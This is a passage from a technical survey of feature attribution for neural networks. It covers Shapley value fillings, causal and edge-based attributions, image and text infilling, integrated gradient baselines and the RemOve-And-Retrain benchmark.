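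Further experiments used data on 6,172 criminal defendants (COMPAS) and on crime in communities across the United States. The sensitive feature was race for the defendants and the white share of the population for the communities. Each classifier relied only on the sensitive feature inside $Z$ and on artificial features correlated with it outside $Z$. Joint sampling, conditional sampling and density weighting all ranked an artificial feature first more often than the sensitive one. ManifoldShap ranked the sensitive feature first in most cases and never ranked an artificial one first. The conditions were ideal for ManifoldShap because the manipulation and the explanation used the same $Z$. An attacker who chose a slightly different region could hide part of the manipulation.

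Errors in the density estimate matter less when the estimate is used only to set the boundary of the region $Z$. In a simulation with 50 features, Taufiq and colleagues tested the exact density and estimates from autoencoders with different amounts of training. ManifoldShap correctly ranked $x_1$ first for 79% to 81% of the inputs in every case, while density weighting never did so for more than 18%. The size of $Z$ matters more. In another simulation, when $Z$ was shrunk until it held only 80% of the data, the attributions for a feature that the model ignores were no longer centred on zero.

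### Correlations close to 1

When two features are always equal, neither can move alone without leaving the data, even with a perfect estimate of the distribution. The networks $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ then agree on every real row, so a method that ignores off-manifold outputs must give both networks the same attributions. A method that gives zero to features a network ignores must give $x_2$ zero for $f$ and $x_1$ zero for $g$. A method with both properties must therefore give both features zero for both networks, even though the output changes whenever the features do. Shapley values cannot all be zero in general, because they must add up to the output's difference from the baseline.

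To see how each method handles the conflict, suppose again that the two temperature sensors' readings differ by a random error with standard deviation 0.1, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.995, and that the network is $x_1 + c\,(x_1 - x_2)$.

ALE gives $x_1$ a slope of $1 + c$, as partial dependence does. If training happened to produce $c = 5$, the slope is 6. Small steps remove the error that comes from evaluating a curved function far from the data, but they still depend on the network's slope across a very thin band, and that slope becomes harder to learn as the band narrows. ALE would need bins narrower than about 0.1 to keep its steps inside the band.

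Restricted permutation moves the importance of both sensors towards zero. The importance of $x_1$ is about 0.02 for $c = 0$ and 0.72 for $c = 5$, compared with 2 and 72 under ordinary shuffling, and it is zero when the sensors agree exactly. These values correctly measure what one sensor adds to the other. But someone who removed every feature with a low importance would lose both sensors and, with them, the temperature. Shuffling the two sensors together prevents this mistake.

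With density weighting, the value function is close to zero when only one sensor is known, because a mixed input such as (1, 0) has a density close to zero. Each sensor therefore receives half of $f(x)p(x) - f(x')p(x')$, whichever one the network uses.

When the two features are almost perfectly correlated, ManifoldShap behaves like conditional sampling. With $x_1$ set to 1, it keeps only draws with $x_2$ near 1, so each sensor gets about 0.5 for the input (1, 1) whatever the value of $c$. In a simulation by Taufiq and colleagues with a correlation of 0.99, its attributions for a feature the model ignores were about as widely spread as those from conditional sampling. The method also discards more draws as the correlation rises. If $Z$ contains the inputs with $x_2$ within two standard deviations of its expected value given $x_1$, the method keeps 48% of the draws at a correlation of 0.9,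 16% at 0.99 and 5% at 0.999. For two continuous features that are exactly equal, no draw qualifies and the value function is undefined.

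## Interventions when input features cause one another

Joint and conditional sampling both use the joint distribution of the features, regardless of why the features are correlated. This distribution is enough to describe what happens when someone changes a number fed to the network, but predicting the network's output after a change in the world also requires knowing which features cause which.

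### Changing the input and changing the world

Typing a higher weight into a program is an input-level intervention and leaves the BMI field unchanged. Changing a patient's actual weight is a world-level intervention and also changes their BMI, so the network receives two new values at the next check-up. Both interventions are written $do(x_1 = a)$, and in both cases the quantity of interest here is the network's output, not the patient's health.

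Suppose that $f = x_1 + x_2$, that both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and that $x_1$ is set to 2. An input-level intervention leaves $x_2$ with its mean of 0, so the average output is 2. The result of a world-level intervention depends on where the correlation comes from:

- If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, through $x_2 = 0.9x_1$ plus noise, then $x_2$ rises to an average of 1.8 and the output to 3.8.
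- If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, the intervention overrides that mechanism and leaves $x_2$ alone, so the average output is 2.
- If a third factor causes both, the intervention cuts its influence on $x_1$ only, and the average output is again 2.

Conditional sampling gives 3.8 in all three cases because the joint distribution is the same. For the same reason, no amount of data on these two features can show which case applies.

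The true answer could also be something other than 2 or 3.8. Suppose $x_2 = bx_1 + u$, where a hidden factor influences both $u$ and $x_1$. The world-level effect is then $2 + 2b$, which is 2.8 when $b = 0.4$ and 1 when $b = -0.5$. For any $b$, a suitable $u$ whose covariance with $x_1$ is $0.9 - b$ gives the same joint distribution, so the joint distribution sets no limits on the world-level effect.

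### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define the value function by a world-level intervention:

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

Janzing and colleagues use the same formula but apply $do$ to the program's inputs, which reduces the formula to joint sampling. When $do$ applies to the real features instead, setting a known feature changes the missing features it causes, but not its own causes.

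Take $f = x_1 + x_2$ again, with the input (2, 1), and suppose that $x_1$ causes $x_2$. Then $v(\{1\})$ is 3.8, while $v(\{2\})$ is only 1, because changing an effect does nothing to its cause. The feature $x_1$ contributes 3.8 if it comes first and 3 − 1 = 2 if it comes second, which averages 2.9. The other feature contributes 1 or 3 − 3.8 = −0.8, which averages 0.1. Other assumptions about the causes give other attributions:

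| Value function | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Causal, $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 1.55 | 1.45 |
| Causal, common cause | 2 | 1 |
| Joint sampling | 2 | 1 |
| Conditional sampling | 2.45 | 0.55 |

Heskes and colleagues split each contribution into two parts. The direct effect is the change in the average output when the feature takes its new value and the distribution of the missing features stays the same. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts in response. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, the direct effect of $x_1$ is 2 whichever feature is fixed first. Its indirect effect is 1.8 if $x_1$ is fixed first and 0 if $x_2$ is, which averages to 0.9. Joint sampling measures only direct effects, so it assigns zero attribution to a root cause, such as a genetic marker, that acts entirely through other features.

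Causal Shapley values can also give credit to a feature that the network does not use, but only under certain causal graphs. If the network is $f = x_2$, then $x_1$ gets half of its indirect effect when $x_1$ causes $x_2$, and nothing when $x_2$ causes $x_1$ or the two share a cause. Conditional sampling would give $x_1$ the same credit in all three cases.

Few users could draw a complete causal graph, so the method accepts a partial one. The user sorts the features into groups, with earlier groups causing later ones, and states whether the remaining correlations within each group come from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. The algorithm samples the missing features group by group, conditioning on the features in the groups that cause them. It also conditions on known features in the same group, but only if the features in that group influence one another.

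Joint and conditional sampling are special cases of this scheme in which all features form one group. The scheme reduces to joint sampling if the features share a hidden common cause, and to conditional sampling if they influence one another. Anyone who uses either method to make claims about the world is in effect making the corresponding assumption.

Heskes and colleagues tried causal Shapley values on daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012, using boosted trees trained on the date and the weather. They assumed that the season influences the weather and that the weather variables influence one another. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 °C and the model predicted similar numbers of rentals, 6,117 and 6,241. Joint sampling gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based almost entirely on temperature. Causal Shapley values gave credit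 to both temperature and season, so the explanations for the two days differed.

The argument for the second kind of explanation is that people judge a value against what is usual, and 13 °C is cool for October but mild for December. The causal order is also unusually safe to assume here, since the weather cannot change the date. But there is no correct attribution to compare the results with, and the paper leaves the question of whether people prefer these explanations to user studies. The calculation also assumed that the features were jointly Gaussian, which suits the season badly because the model represents it by the cosine and sine of the date. These pairs of values always lie on a circle, and samples from a Gaussian distribution mostly do not.

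### Asymmetric Shapley values

In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Christopher Frye, Ilya Feige and Colin Rowat had already proposed a different way to use causal knowledge. They keep conditional sampling but average only over the orders in which causes come before their effects. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, the only order left is $x_1$ followed by $x_2$. For the input (2, 1), $x_1$ then gets 3.8 and $x_2$ gets −0.8. The cause gets credit for everything it predicts, including the expected value of its effect, and the effect gets credit only for its deviation from that expected value.

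On the two days with 13 °C, this put most of the emphasis on the season. Heskes and colleagues think that such an explanation may be preferable for a clear sequence of events, where people tend to blame the root cause. But when two features share a hidden cause, neither comes first, so the method uses ordinary conditional sampling and attributes to $x_1$ an effect on $x_2$ that no intervention would produce.

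The attributions can also jump when someone adds a causal arrow that has no effect. Suppose a network returns 1 if exactly one of two yes/no features is on (the XOR function), and the features are independent and each on half the time. Knowing one feature doesn't change the expected output, so the feature added second gets the whole attribution. For an input with output 1, the output is 1/2 above its average, and each feature gets 1/4 when averaged over the two orders. If a user then declares that $x_1$ causes $x_2$ with zero strength, only the order with $x_1$ first is allowed, and the attributions become 0 for $x_1$ and 1/2 for $x_2$.

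Heskes and colleagues confirmed the jump with trained neural networks, using 100 runs for each causal strength. In the same test, causal Shapley values changed smoothly and approached the values from joint sampling as the causal strength went to zero. They are therefore safer to use when it is unclear whether a weak causal link exists.

### Recurrent networks that reuse their outputs

Some recurrent networks use each output as the next input. The causal links between inputs are then part of the program, so nobody has to guess them. Setting one input changes the later ones, which means that the feedforward argument for using observed means and covariances no longer holds. Chattopadhyay and colleagues have a separate algorithm for this case. To find how the output at time $t$ responds to feature $i$ at an earlier time $s$, it takes these steps:

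1. Take every training sequence up to time $s$ and set feature $i$ at that time to $a$. Earlier inputs keep their recorded values, because the intervention cannot change the past.
2. Run the network forward from there, feeding each output back in as the next input.
3. Compute the means and covariances of the inputs over all these simulated sequences.
4. Put them into the Taylor formula in place of the observed ones, then repeat everything for the next value of $a$.

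Every value of $a$ requires a run through all the training sequences, so the formula loses most of its speed advantage over direct sampling. The last two steps also seem unnecessary, because each simulated sequence already produces an output at time $t$, and the average of these outputs is the interventional expectation, with no Taylor error.

To save computation, the method ignores inputs beyond a certain lag, which it estimates from the network's derivatives. The lag was about 20 seconds for an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, trained on NASA flight recordings to predict a flight's trajectory one step at a time. Chattopadhyay and colleagues examined a flight that landed on a slippery runway, where the pilot could not brake in time and the aircraft accelerated steeply after touchdown. They computed attributions for the lateral acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown. Lateral acceleration,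 longitudinal acceleration, pitch and roll all had strong effects over the preceding seven seconds, which agreed with the official report on the flight. The attribution map for a normal flight showed no particular structure. The maps from integrated gradients did not differ starkly between the two flights.

The result is plausible, but it rests on a visual comparison of two flights, and recent acceleration, pitch and roll would be expected to help a network predict acceleration. Although the inputs cause one another, these are still interventions on a program, because the network simulates the rest of the flight. Their results apply to the aircraft only if the network has learned how an aircraft responds to a change, and not just which readings tend to follow one another.

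### Building causal links into the network

Reddy and colleagues add connections between a feedforward network's inputs so that it can represent the effects of one input on another. In their example, socioeconomic status influences education and job role, education influences job role, and all three influence income. The modified network has a connection for each of the effects between inputs.

Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the added connections stay frozen while the rest of the network learns from complete rows of data. In the second, the network receives only the features that have no causes in the graph and computes the others through the added connections, and all the weights can change. The loss in this phase also penalizes the squared difference between the computed and recorded features, so that the connections learn how one feature affects another. The graph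 can be incomplete, but then the method captures indirect effects only along the links in the graph.

The direct effect of changing $x_1$ from a baseline value to $a$ is the change in the network's output when the features that $x_1$ causes stay as they were under the baseline. The indirect effect is the change in the output when $x_1$ stays at the baseline and those features change to what they would be under $a$. For $f = x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and the baseline is 0, setting $x_1$ to 2 has a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of 1.8. The distinction matters for fairness because one might object to a network that uses socioeconomic status directly, yet accept that status affects the prediction through education.

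Reddy and colleagues describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, but this fails when the features interact. For $f = x_1x_2$ with the same baseline, both effects are 0, while the total effect is 2 × 1.8 = 3.6. Causal Shapley values avoid the problem because they measure the indirect effect after $x_1$ has taken its new value. Reddy and colleagues' method also trains a new network, so it cannot explain one that is already in use.

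### Intervening on one arrow at a time

A world-level intervention on a feature changes its value for everything that depends on it, whereas an edge intervention changes only the value passed along one arrow of the causal graph. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) use edge interventions in DAG-SHAP, which they describe in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. The players in the Shapley calculation are the arrows, including those from the features to the output. In each ordering of the players, the arrows into a feature must come before the arrows out of it. A feature's attribution is the sum of the Shapley values of its outgoing arrows.

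If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, the graph has an arrow from $x_1$ to $x_2$ and an arrow from each feature to the output. For $f = x_1 + x_2$ and the input (2, 1), the arrow from $x_1$ to $x_2$ raises the average of $x_2$ from 0 to 1.8, and the arrow from $x_1$ to the output adds 2. The arrow from $x_2$ to the output replaces 1.8 with the actual value of 1. DAG-SHAP therefore attributes 3.8 to $x_1$ and −0.8 to $x_2$, the same as asymmetric Shapley values. The two methods differ when features interact, because DAG-SHAP can add the arrow from $x_2$ to the output before the one from $x_1$ to the output. For $f = x_1x_2$, DAG-SHAP gives 2.17 and −1.07, while asymmetric Shapley values are 2.7 and −1.6.

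Sun and colleagues argue for intervening on edges with an example in which $X_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus a second uniform variable. The output is the larger of the two features, which is always $X_2$. For the input (1, 2), DAG-SHAP gives 1.5 to $x_1$ and 0.5 to $x_2$, while causal Shapley values give 0.75 and 1.25. Sun and colleagues call the second result misleading because $x_2$ gets credit for the part of its value that comes from $x_1$.

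The objection to inherited credit is sound, but the large share for $x_1$ comes from the baseline. The example uses 0 as the output when no arrow is fixed, whereas elsewhere the paper uses the average output, which here is 1. With a baseline of 1, DAG-SHAP gives each feature 0.5, while causal Shapley values give 0.25 and 0.75. The equal split seems right, since $X_1$ and the added variable are both 1 and contribute equally to $X_2$.

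Sun and colleagues made a reference attribution for their experiments. They split each feature that has several outgoing arrows into copies with one arrow each, computed asymmetric Shapley values for the copies, and added them up. The table gives each method's average absolute distance from this reference for neural networks.

| Method | Synthetic data | Census income | Young men's wages |
|---|---|---|---|
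| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Joint sampling | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional sampling | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Causal Shapley values | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

DAG-SHAP was expected to come closest to the reference, because giving each arrow its own copy of a feature is nearly the same as treating arrows as players. The other rows are more informative. On two of the three datasets, joint sampling, which uses no causal graph, came closer to the reference than causal Shapley values did. Evidently, the results of methods that use the same correct graph can differ more from one another than from those of a method that uses no graph.

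### Actual causes of a single decision

Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, look for sets of features instead of assigning numbers. They use a definition of actual causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A set of features is an actual cause of a decision if it meets these conditions:

- The features have the values in question, and the network made the decision.
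- Changing those values would change the decision, possibly while some other features stay fixed at their actual values. All remaining features respond according to the causal model.
- No smaller part of the set would be enough.

In their example, a network estimates a loan applicant's risk of default from five yes/no features. The applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. The network returns 0.66, above the bank's high-risk threshold of 0.5. In the causal model, a high income leads to high expenses. Changing income to low therefore also changes expenses, unless the test holds them fixed.

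The number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of features, so the algorithm tests them in groups. It starts without choosing which features to hold fixed and calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's output across all the choices. If every output within the bounds leads to the same decision, it doesn't have to test the combinations in that group separately. Otherwise it splits the group and tries again. Within three minutes per case, it found all the minimal causes in graphs with up to 28 features. In 68.7% of cases there was more than one minimal cause, so a method that reports only one would often leave out others.

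In a case study on a US food assistance programme, ignoring the links between features more than doubled the median number of reported causes. Strobel and colleagues say that 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious, assuming their own causal model is correct.

This method needs exact equations as well as arrows, and the choice of equations can change the result, as in the loan example. The equations predict negative cashflow for people with high expenses and no high income. This applicant has a high income but negative cashflow, so in the model a background factor must be reversing the prediction. If the applicant lost the high income and expenses stayed the same, that factor would reverse the new prediction too, and cashflow would no longer be negative. Few bankers would expect this, and a different equation with the same arrows could avoid it. The method is also limited to yes/no features,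 so users must first divide quantities such as income at a threshold.

### When the causal graph is wrong

All the world-level methods take the causal graph from the user, and a wrong graph can change the attributions with nothing in the data to show the error. The intrinsic causal contribution is an extreme example. Janzing and colleagues proposed it, and Rathore (2025) applies it to neural networks in *Causal Explanations in Deep Learning Systems*. It expresses every feature in terms of independent noise variables, one per feature, and measures how much of the output's variance comes from each noise variable.

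Suppose that $f = x_1 + x_2$ and that $x_1$ causes $x_2$, with $x_1 = u_1$ and $x_2 = 0.9u_1 + 0.436u_2$. The output is then $1.9u_1 + 0.436u_2$. Its variance is 3.8, of which 3.61, or 95%, comes from $u_1$. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$ instead, the same calculation attributes 95% of the variance to $x_2$. The attribution therefore depends on the causal direction, even though the network and the joint distribution are the same in both cases.

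Strobel and colleagues mention that one can learn a causal model from observational data. This requires further assumptions, and for two jointly normal features, both causal directions fit equally well. Hidden common causes are another risk, and Reddy and colleagues must assume there are none. Suppose that $x_1$ has an effect of 0.4 on $x_2$ and that a hidden factor accounts for the rest of their correlation of 0.9. An analysis that attributes the whole correlation to $x_1$ gives 3.8 for setting $x_1$ to 2, when the correct answer is 2.8. The grouping scheme for causal Shapley values has no setting for this mixture of a causal effect and a hidden common cause. Heskes and colleagues point out that even with a complete graph, one can't always calculate an effect from observed data.

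Parts of a graph are often easy to defend, for example that age influences occupation and not the reverse. For the rest, a user can compute the attributions under every plausible graph and report the range. In the example with the input (2, 1), the causal Shapley value of $x_1$ lies between 1.55 and 2.9 under the three simple graphs. It is larger than the value of $x_2$ under all three, so the ranking is better supported than either value.

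## Replacing pixels and words in images and text

A typical input to an image classifier has 224 × 224 pixels, and a pixel's neighbours nearly determine its value. Changing one pixel hardly affects the output, so methods for images usually remove whole regions and must fill in thousands of strongly dependent values at once. Texts have fewer parts, but removed words also need a replacement, and there is no average word to use.

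The visible part of the image or text corresponds to the known features in the value function, and the removed part to the missing ones.

### Grey squares, blur and borrowed pixels

Most of the common replacements resemble one of the five fillings, but some match none of them.

| Replacement | Content of the gap | Closest filling |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | black pixels, or a vector of zeros for a word | none, unless zero is the average |
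| Grey | the average colour of the training images | mean filling |
| Noise | a random colour for each pixel | independent sampling, but from an invented distribution |
| Blur | a smoothed copy of the original region | none |
| Another image | the same region of a random training image | joint sampling |
| Local average | the average of nearby visible pixels | the mean of conditional sampling |
| Generative infilling | a plausible continuation of the visible part | conditional sampling |
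| Deletion or mask token | nothing, or a special symbol | none |
| Language model | words that fit the remaining text | conditional sampling |

None of these corresponds to the mean-and-covariance approximation. With three colour values per pixel, its covariance matrix would have more than 22 billion entries.

Replacing a pixel with zero can turn it black or grey. Many programs subtract the average colour from an image before passing it to the network, and a zero inserted after that step is grey. Researchers who replace pixels with zeros should therefore report whether they do so before or after the subtraction.

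Blur changes an image less visibly than a grey square does, but it computes the new pixels partly from the ones they replace. A blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels erases a bird's eye but leaves the bird's colour and rough outline. If the output stays the same after blurring, the network may still be using the region.

### Infilling with a generative model

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, proposed replacing pixels with content that fits the rest of the image. This is conditional sampling, with a generative model supplying the conditional distribution. They tried a variational autoencoder and a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. For the autoencoder, they used the average prediction because it worked better than random draws,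 so that version approximates the conditional mean rather than the whole distribution.

Their method, FIDO, looks for the smallest region that is enough for the classifier to recognise the object. It gives each cell of a coarse grid a probability of staying visible, draws random masks from these probabilities and fills in the hidden cells. It then adjusts the probabilities to keep the class score high with few visible cells. The opposite search, for the smallest region whose removal lowers the score, marked more irrelevant pixels. Chang and colleagues suspect this search is too easy, because a small change can raise the probability of any of the other 999 classes.

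They compared six fillings on 50,000 images. The localisation error is the share of images in which a box around the important pixels does not match a box people drew around the object. The saliency metric is low when the box is small and the classifier still recognises its contents after enlargement. Lower values are better for both.

| Filling | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
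| Grey | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Local average | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The GAN did best on the saliency metric and worst on localisation. Chang and colleagues argue that their maps mark only the few pixels the classifier needs, which need not fill the box around an object. That is reasonable, but both tests are weak. A box that always covers the central half of the picture scored 46.9% on localisation, where only the local average beat it, and 0.414 on the saliency metric, where only the GAN did.

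Another test measured how many pixels had to be replaced, in order of importance, to lower the class score. The GAN version needed the fewest. The replacement pixels came from the same GAN, which could favour that version, although the autoencoder and the local average also did better than grey, blur and noise.

### When the filling restores the evidence

When a good generative model fills in a removed part of an image, it can restore what was there. Suppose a network diagnoses X-rays partly from a hospital's label in the corner, and an auditor removes the label to test whether the network uses it. If the rest of the image is typical of that hospital, the generative model may redraw the label. The diagnosis would then stay the same, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the network ignores the label.

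The arithmetic is the same as for tabular data. Suppose two standardized patch values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, have a correlation of 0.99, both equal 2, and the network computes $f = x_1$. Replacing $x_1$ with its mean lowers the output from 2 to 0. Conditional sampling replaces it with 1.98 on average, so the output falls by an average of only 0.02. A generative model that captures the correlation more accurately therefore gives a smaller measured effect.

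Chang and colleagues tested how well the restoration works by removing random pixels from 1,000 images, filling the gaps and recording the classifier's probability for the correct class. The probability was consistently higher when the gaps were filled by the autoencoder or the GAN than with grey, blur or noise. They count this as a success, since random gaps should not destroy the object. But restoring what was removed is a disadvantage when the aim is to remove evidence.

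Conditional sampling does not help an auditor who wants to know what the network uses, even if one can defend it as a measure of information, as with proxies in tabular data.

A more practical reply is to remove all the related evidence together. FIDO can do this because its regions may have any shape, but its search for a small sufficient region has a similar weakness. If a duck's beak stays visible and the GAN fills in a duck around it, FIDO attributes the classification entirely to the beak, even if the classifier mainly responds to the body. The result therefore reflects both the generative model and the classifier.

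*GANMEX* (2020) uses a GAN to produce a baseline image for a comparison between two classes. A baseline that shows a goose instead of a duck should not contain the evidence for "duck", so it is less likely to restore that evidence. The explanation then covers only why the network chose duck over goose. With any method, the filled-in images should be inspected to check that they have not restored the evidence the test was meant to remove.

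### Deleting, masking and sampling words

Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and convert each token into a vector called an embedding. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing tokens:

- deleting them, which shortens the text;
- replacing them with a mask token;
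- setting their embeddings to zero;
- changing the attention mask, so that the rest of the network takes no input from their positions;
- averaging the predictions over words that a language model proposes for the gaps.

Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the loss of accuracy. Every removal method was applied to the same tokens, so they attribute the differences in lost accuracy between methods to how much the altered texts differed from the models' training data.

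The mask token and the attention mask did best. The largest margin by which the better of the two beat the third-best method ranged from 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. Zero embeddings were as much as 10 points worse than mask tokens. One likely reason is that BERT and RoBERTa had learned to predict masked words before they were trained on these tasks, so their earlier training had already included the mask token.

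Replacing words with a language model's suggestions often gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best method. This is surprising because it is the only one of the five methods that approximates conditional sampling, and it would be the most accurate if the classifier and the language model were both perfect. The poor result therefore reflects errors in at least one of the two models. When most of a sentence is missing, the suggested words may not fit together, or they may form a fluent sentence with a different meaning. A mask leaves the sentiment of a review open, but putting "terrible" in the gap in a positive review adds evidence for the wrong answer, so accuracy can fall even when the text isn't strange.

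These rankings may not apply to current chatbots. Most chatbots use models that predict each token from the preceding ones and were never trained with a mask token. These models also cannot directly sample a missing word conditioned on the text both before and after it.

### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). For an input $x$ and a baseline $b$, the attribution of feature $i$ is

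$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(\alpha x + (1-\alpha)b\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the point where the gradient of $f$ is evaluated moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. In practice, one averages the gradient over a few dozen points on this line. The features' attributions add up to $f(x) - f(b)$.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain why these numbers are causal. The derivative at a point is the limit of

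$$\frac{f(\text{point with feature } i \text{ raised by } \varepsilon) - f(\text{point})}{\varepsilon}$$

as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. The numerator is the effect of an intervention that raises feature $i$ slightly and holds the other features where they are. Integrated gradients average these small effects along the line and multiply the average by the feature's distance from the baseline. The other features take none of the five fillings. At each point they have a blend of their baseline and input values, in the same proportion as feature $i$.

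The attributions also sum to the effect of a single intervention that replaces the whole baseline with the input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends this to the inside of a network. If the baseline is the internal representation of a second input, the attributions sum to the effect of swapping one representation for the other, although making the swap directly takes far less computation. A single attribution is less informative. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a network adds 3, 4, 5 and 2. One hidden unit sums the first two numbers and another sums the last two. Both get an attribution of 7, so the attributions don't show that the units use different inputs.

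The formula doesn't keep the line on the data manifold, as the genetic data showed. If the baseline is black, the points on the line are darkened copies of the photograph, and those nearest the baseline are almost entirely black. If the baseline is another photograph, the points look like double exposures. In text, a point halfway between the embedding of "good" and that of a mask token generally doesn't correspond to any word.

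Such points can account for the entire attribution. Suppose the class score rises until the photograph reaches a fifth of its normal brightness and then stays constant. The gradient is zero on the remaining four fifths of the line, so all the attribution comes from images darker than any in the training data.

The straight line is also only one possible path. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) gives the formula for an arbitrary curve $r(t)$, which multiplies the gradient by the curve's speed $r_i'(t)$ in direction $i$. For $f = x_1x_2$, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the straight line gives each feature 0.5. A path that first raises $x_1$ and then $x_2$ gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. Sarpong and Commey list alternatives that run through progressively blurred images or follow a generative model. Paths that follow a generative model may stay closer to real data, but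 even a path through real data can leave the division of credit undetermined, as in the example of the two temperature sensors.

The choice of baseline matters at least as much. Suppose a dark pixel is evidence for "black cat", and each pixel adds $2(1 - x_i)$ to the score, where $x_i$ is 0 for black and 1 for white. A black pixel's attribution is then 0 with a black baseline, 1 with a grey one and 2 with a white one. Black pixels never receive credit with a black baseline, because $x_i - b_i$ is zero. Averaging the attributions over many training images used as baselines avoids relying on one colour, and is the counterpart of joint sampling.

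The axioms do not determine which baseline to use. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later papers found counterexamples to the original claim that integrated gradients was the only method to satisfy certain axioms, and they prove that it is unique under four other sets of axioms. These results concern the attributions for a baseline that has already been chosen.

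### Removing pixels and retraining the network

A common test of an attribution method removes the pixels it ranks highest and checks how far the classifier's accuracy falls. A large fall could mean that the pixels were important or that the network cannot handle images full of grey dots. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, designed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) to separate the two. (The first author is Sara Hooker, not the Hooker of the ten-feature simulation.) The procedure has four steps:

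1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share, such as 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average over five training runs.

A control experiment replaced 90% of the pixels at random. A ResNet-50 classifier had an accuracy of 76.68% on unaltered images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On the altered images, its accuracy was 0.5% without retraining and 63.53% with retraining. The altered images therefore still contained enough information to recover at least 63 of the 76 points lost without retraining.

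Sara Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all the uninformative features, 75% of the total, had been removed.

On three image datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also found integrated gradients weak on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, where accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels ranked highest by the method were removed.

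These results are weaker evidence about the original network than they seem, because the retrained network learns to predict the class from whatever pixels remain, which is close to what conditional sampling estimates. If two pixels carry the same information, removing one has no effect, even if the original network used only that one. Retraining can therefore restore the removed evidence, as a generative model can. Sara Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features and recommend testing many removal levels, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is gone. *GANMEX*, whose baselines beat a zero baseline under ROAR, describes ROAR as more of a test of which features matter in the dataset. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the positions of the missing pixels can be a clue to the class. For example, a grey patch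 in the shape of a bird still indicates that the image contained a bird.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023, revised 2026) tested how easily one can improve a ROAR score without a better explanation in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They smoothed finished attribution maps with a standard Gaussian filter, which has no access to the network or the image and so cannot add information about the network. Smoothing still lowered the retrained accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons. A second filter lowered it in 74, and the results were similar for ROAD, a variant of ROAR with a different removal procedure.

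The likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are correlated. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs, either as randomly scattered pixels or as a single randomly placed rectangle. The retrained network reached 71% accuracy with scattered pixels removed and 28% with a rectangle removed. A scattered missing pixel usually still has neighbours that carry nearly the same information, but a rectangle removes most of those neighbours too. Smoothing turns scattered maps into solid patches, so it improves the score whether or not the patches matter to the network. The experiments used ResNets, so the bias may be stronger or weaker in the vision transformers that many current systems use.

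### Training with masked inputs

Hase and colleagues object to part of the reasoning behind ROAR. They argue that if replacing tokens lowers a fixed network's confidence, there is no doubt that the replacement caused the drop. Training a network so that the altered text is familiar would produce a different network.

They see a problem because users expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from data. Suppose a model classifies the sentiment of single words, and each explanation replaces the word with a mask token and compares the model's two outputs. If the sentiment data contain no masks, the output for the mask depends largely on the random starting weights and the designer's settings.

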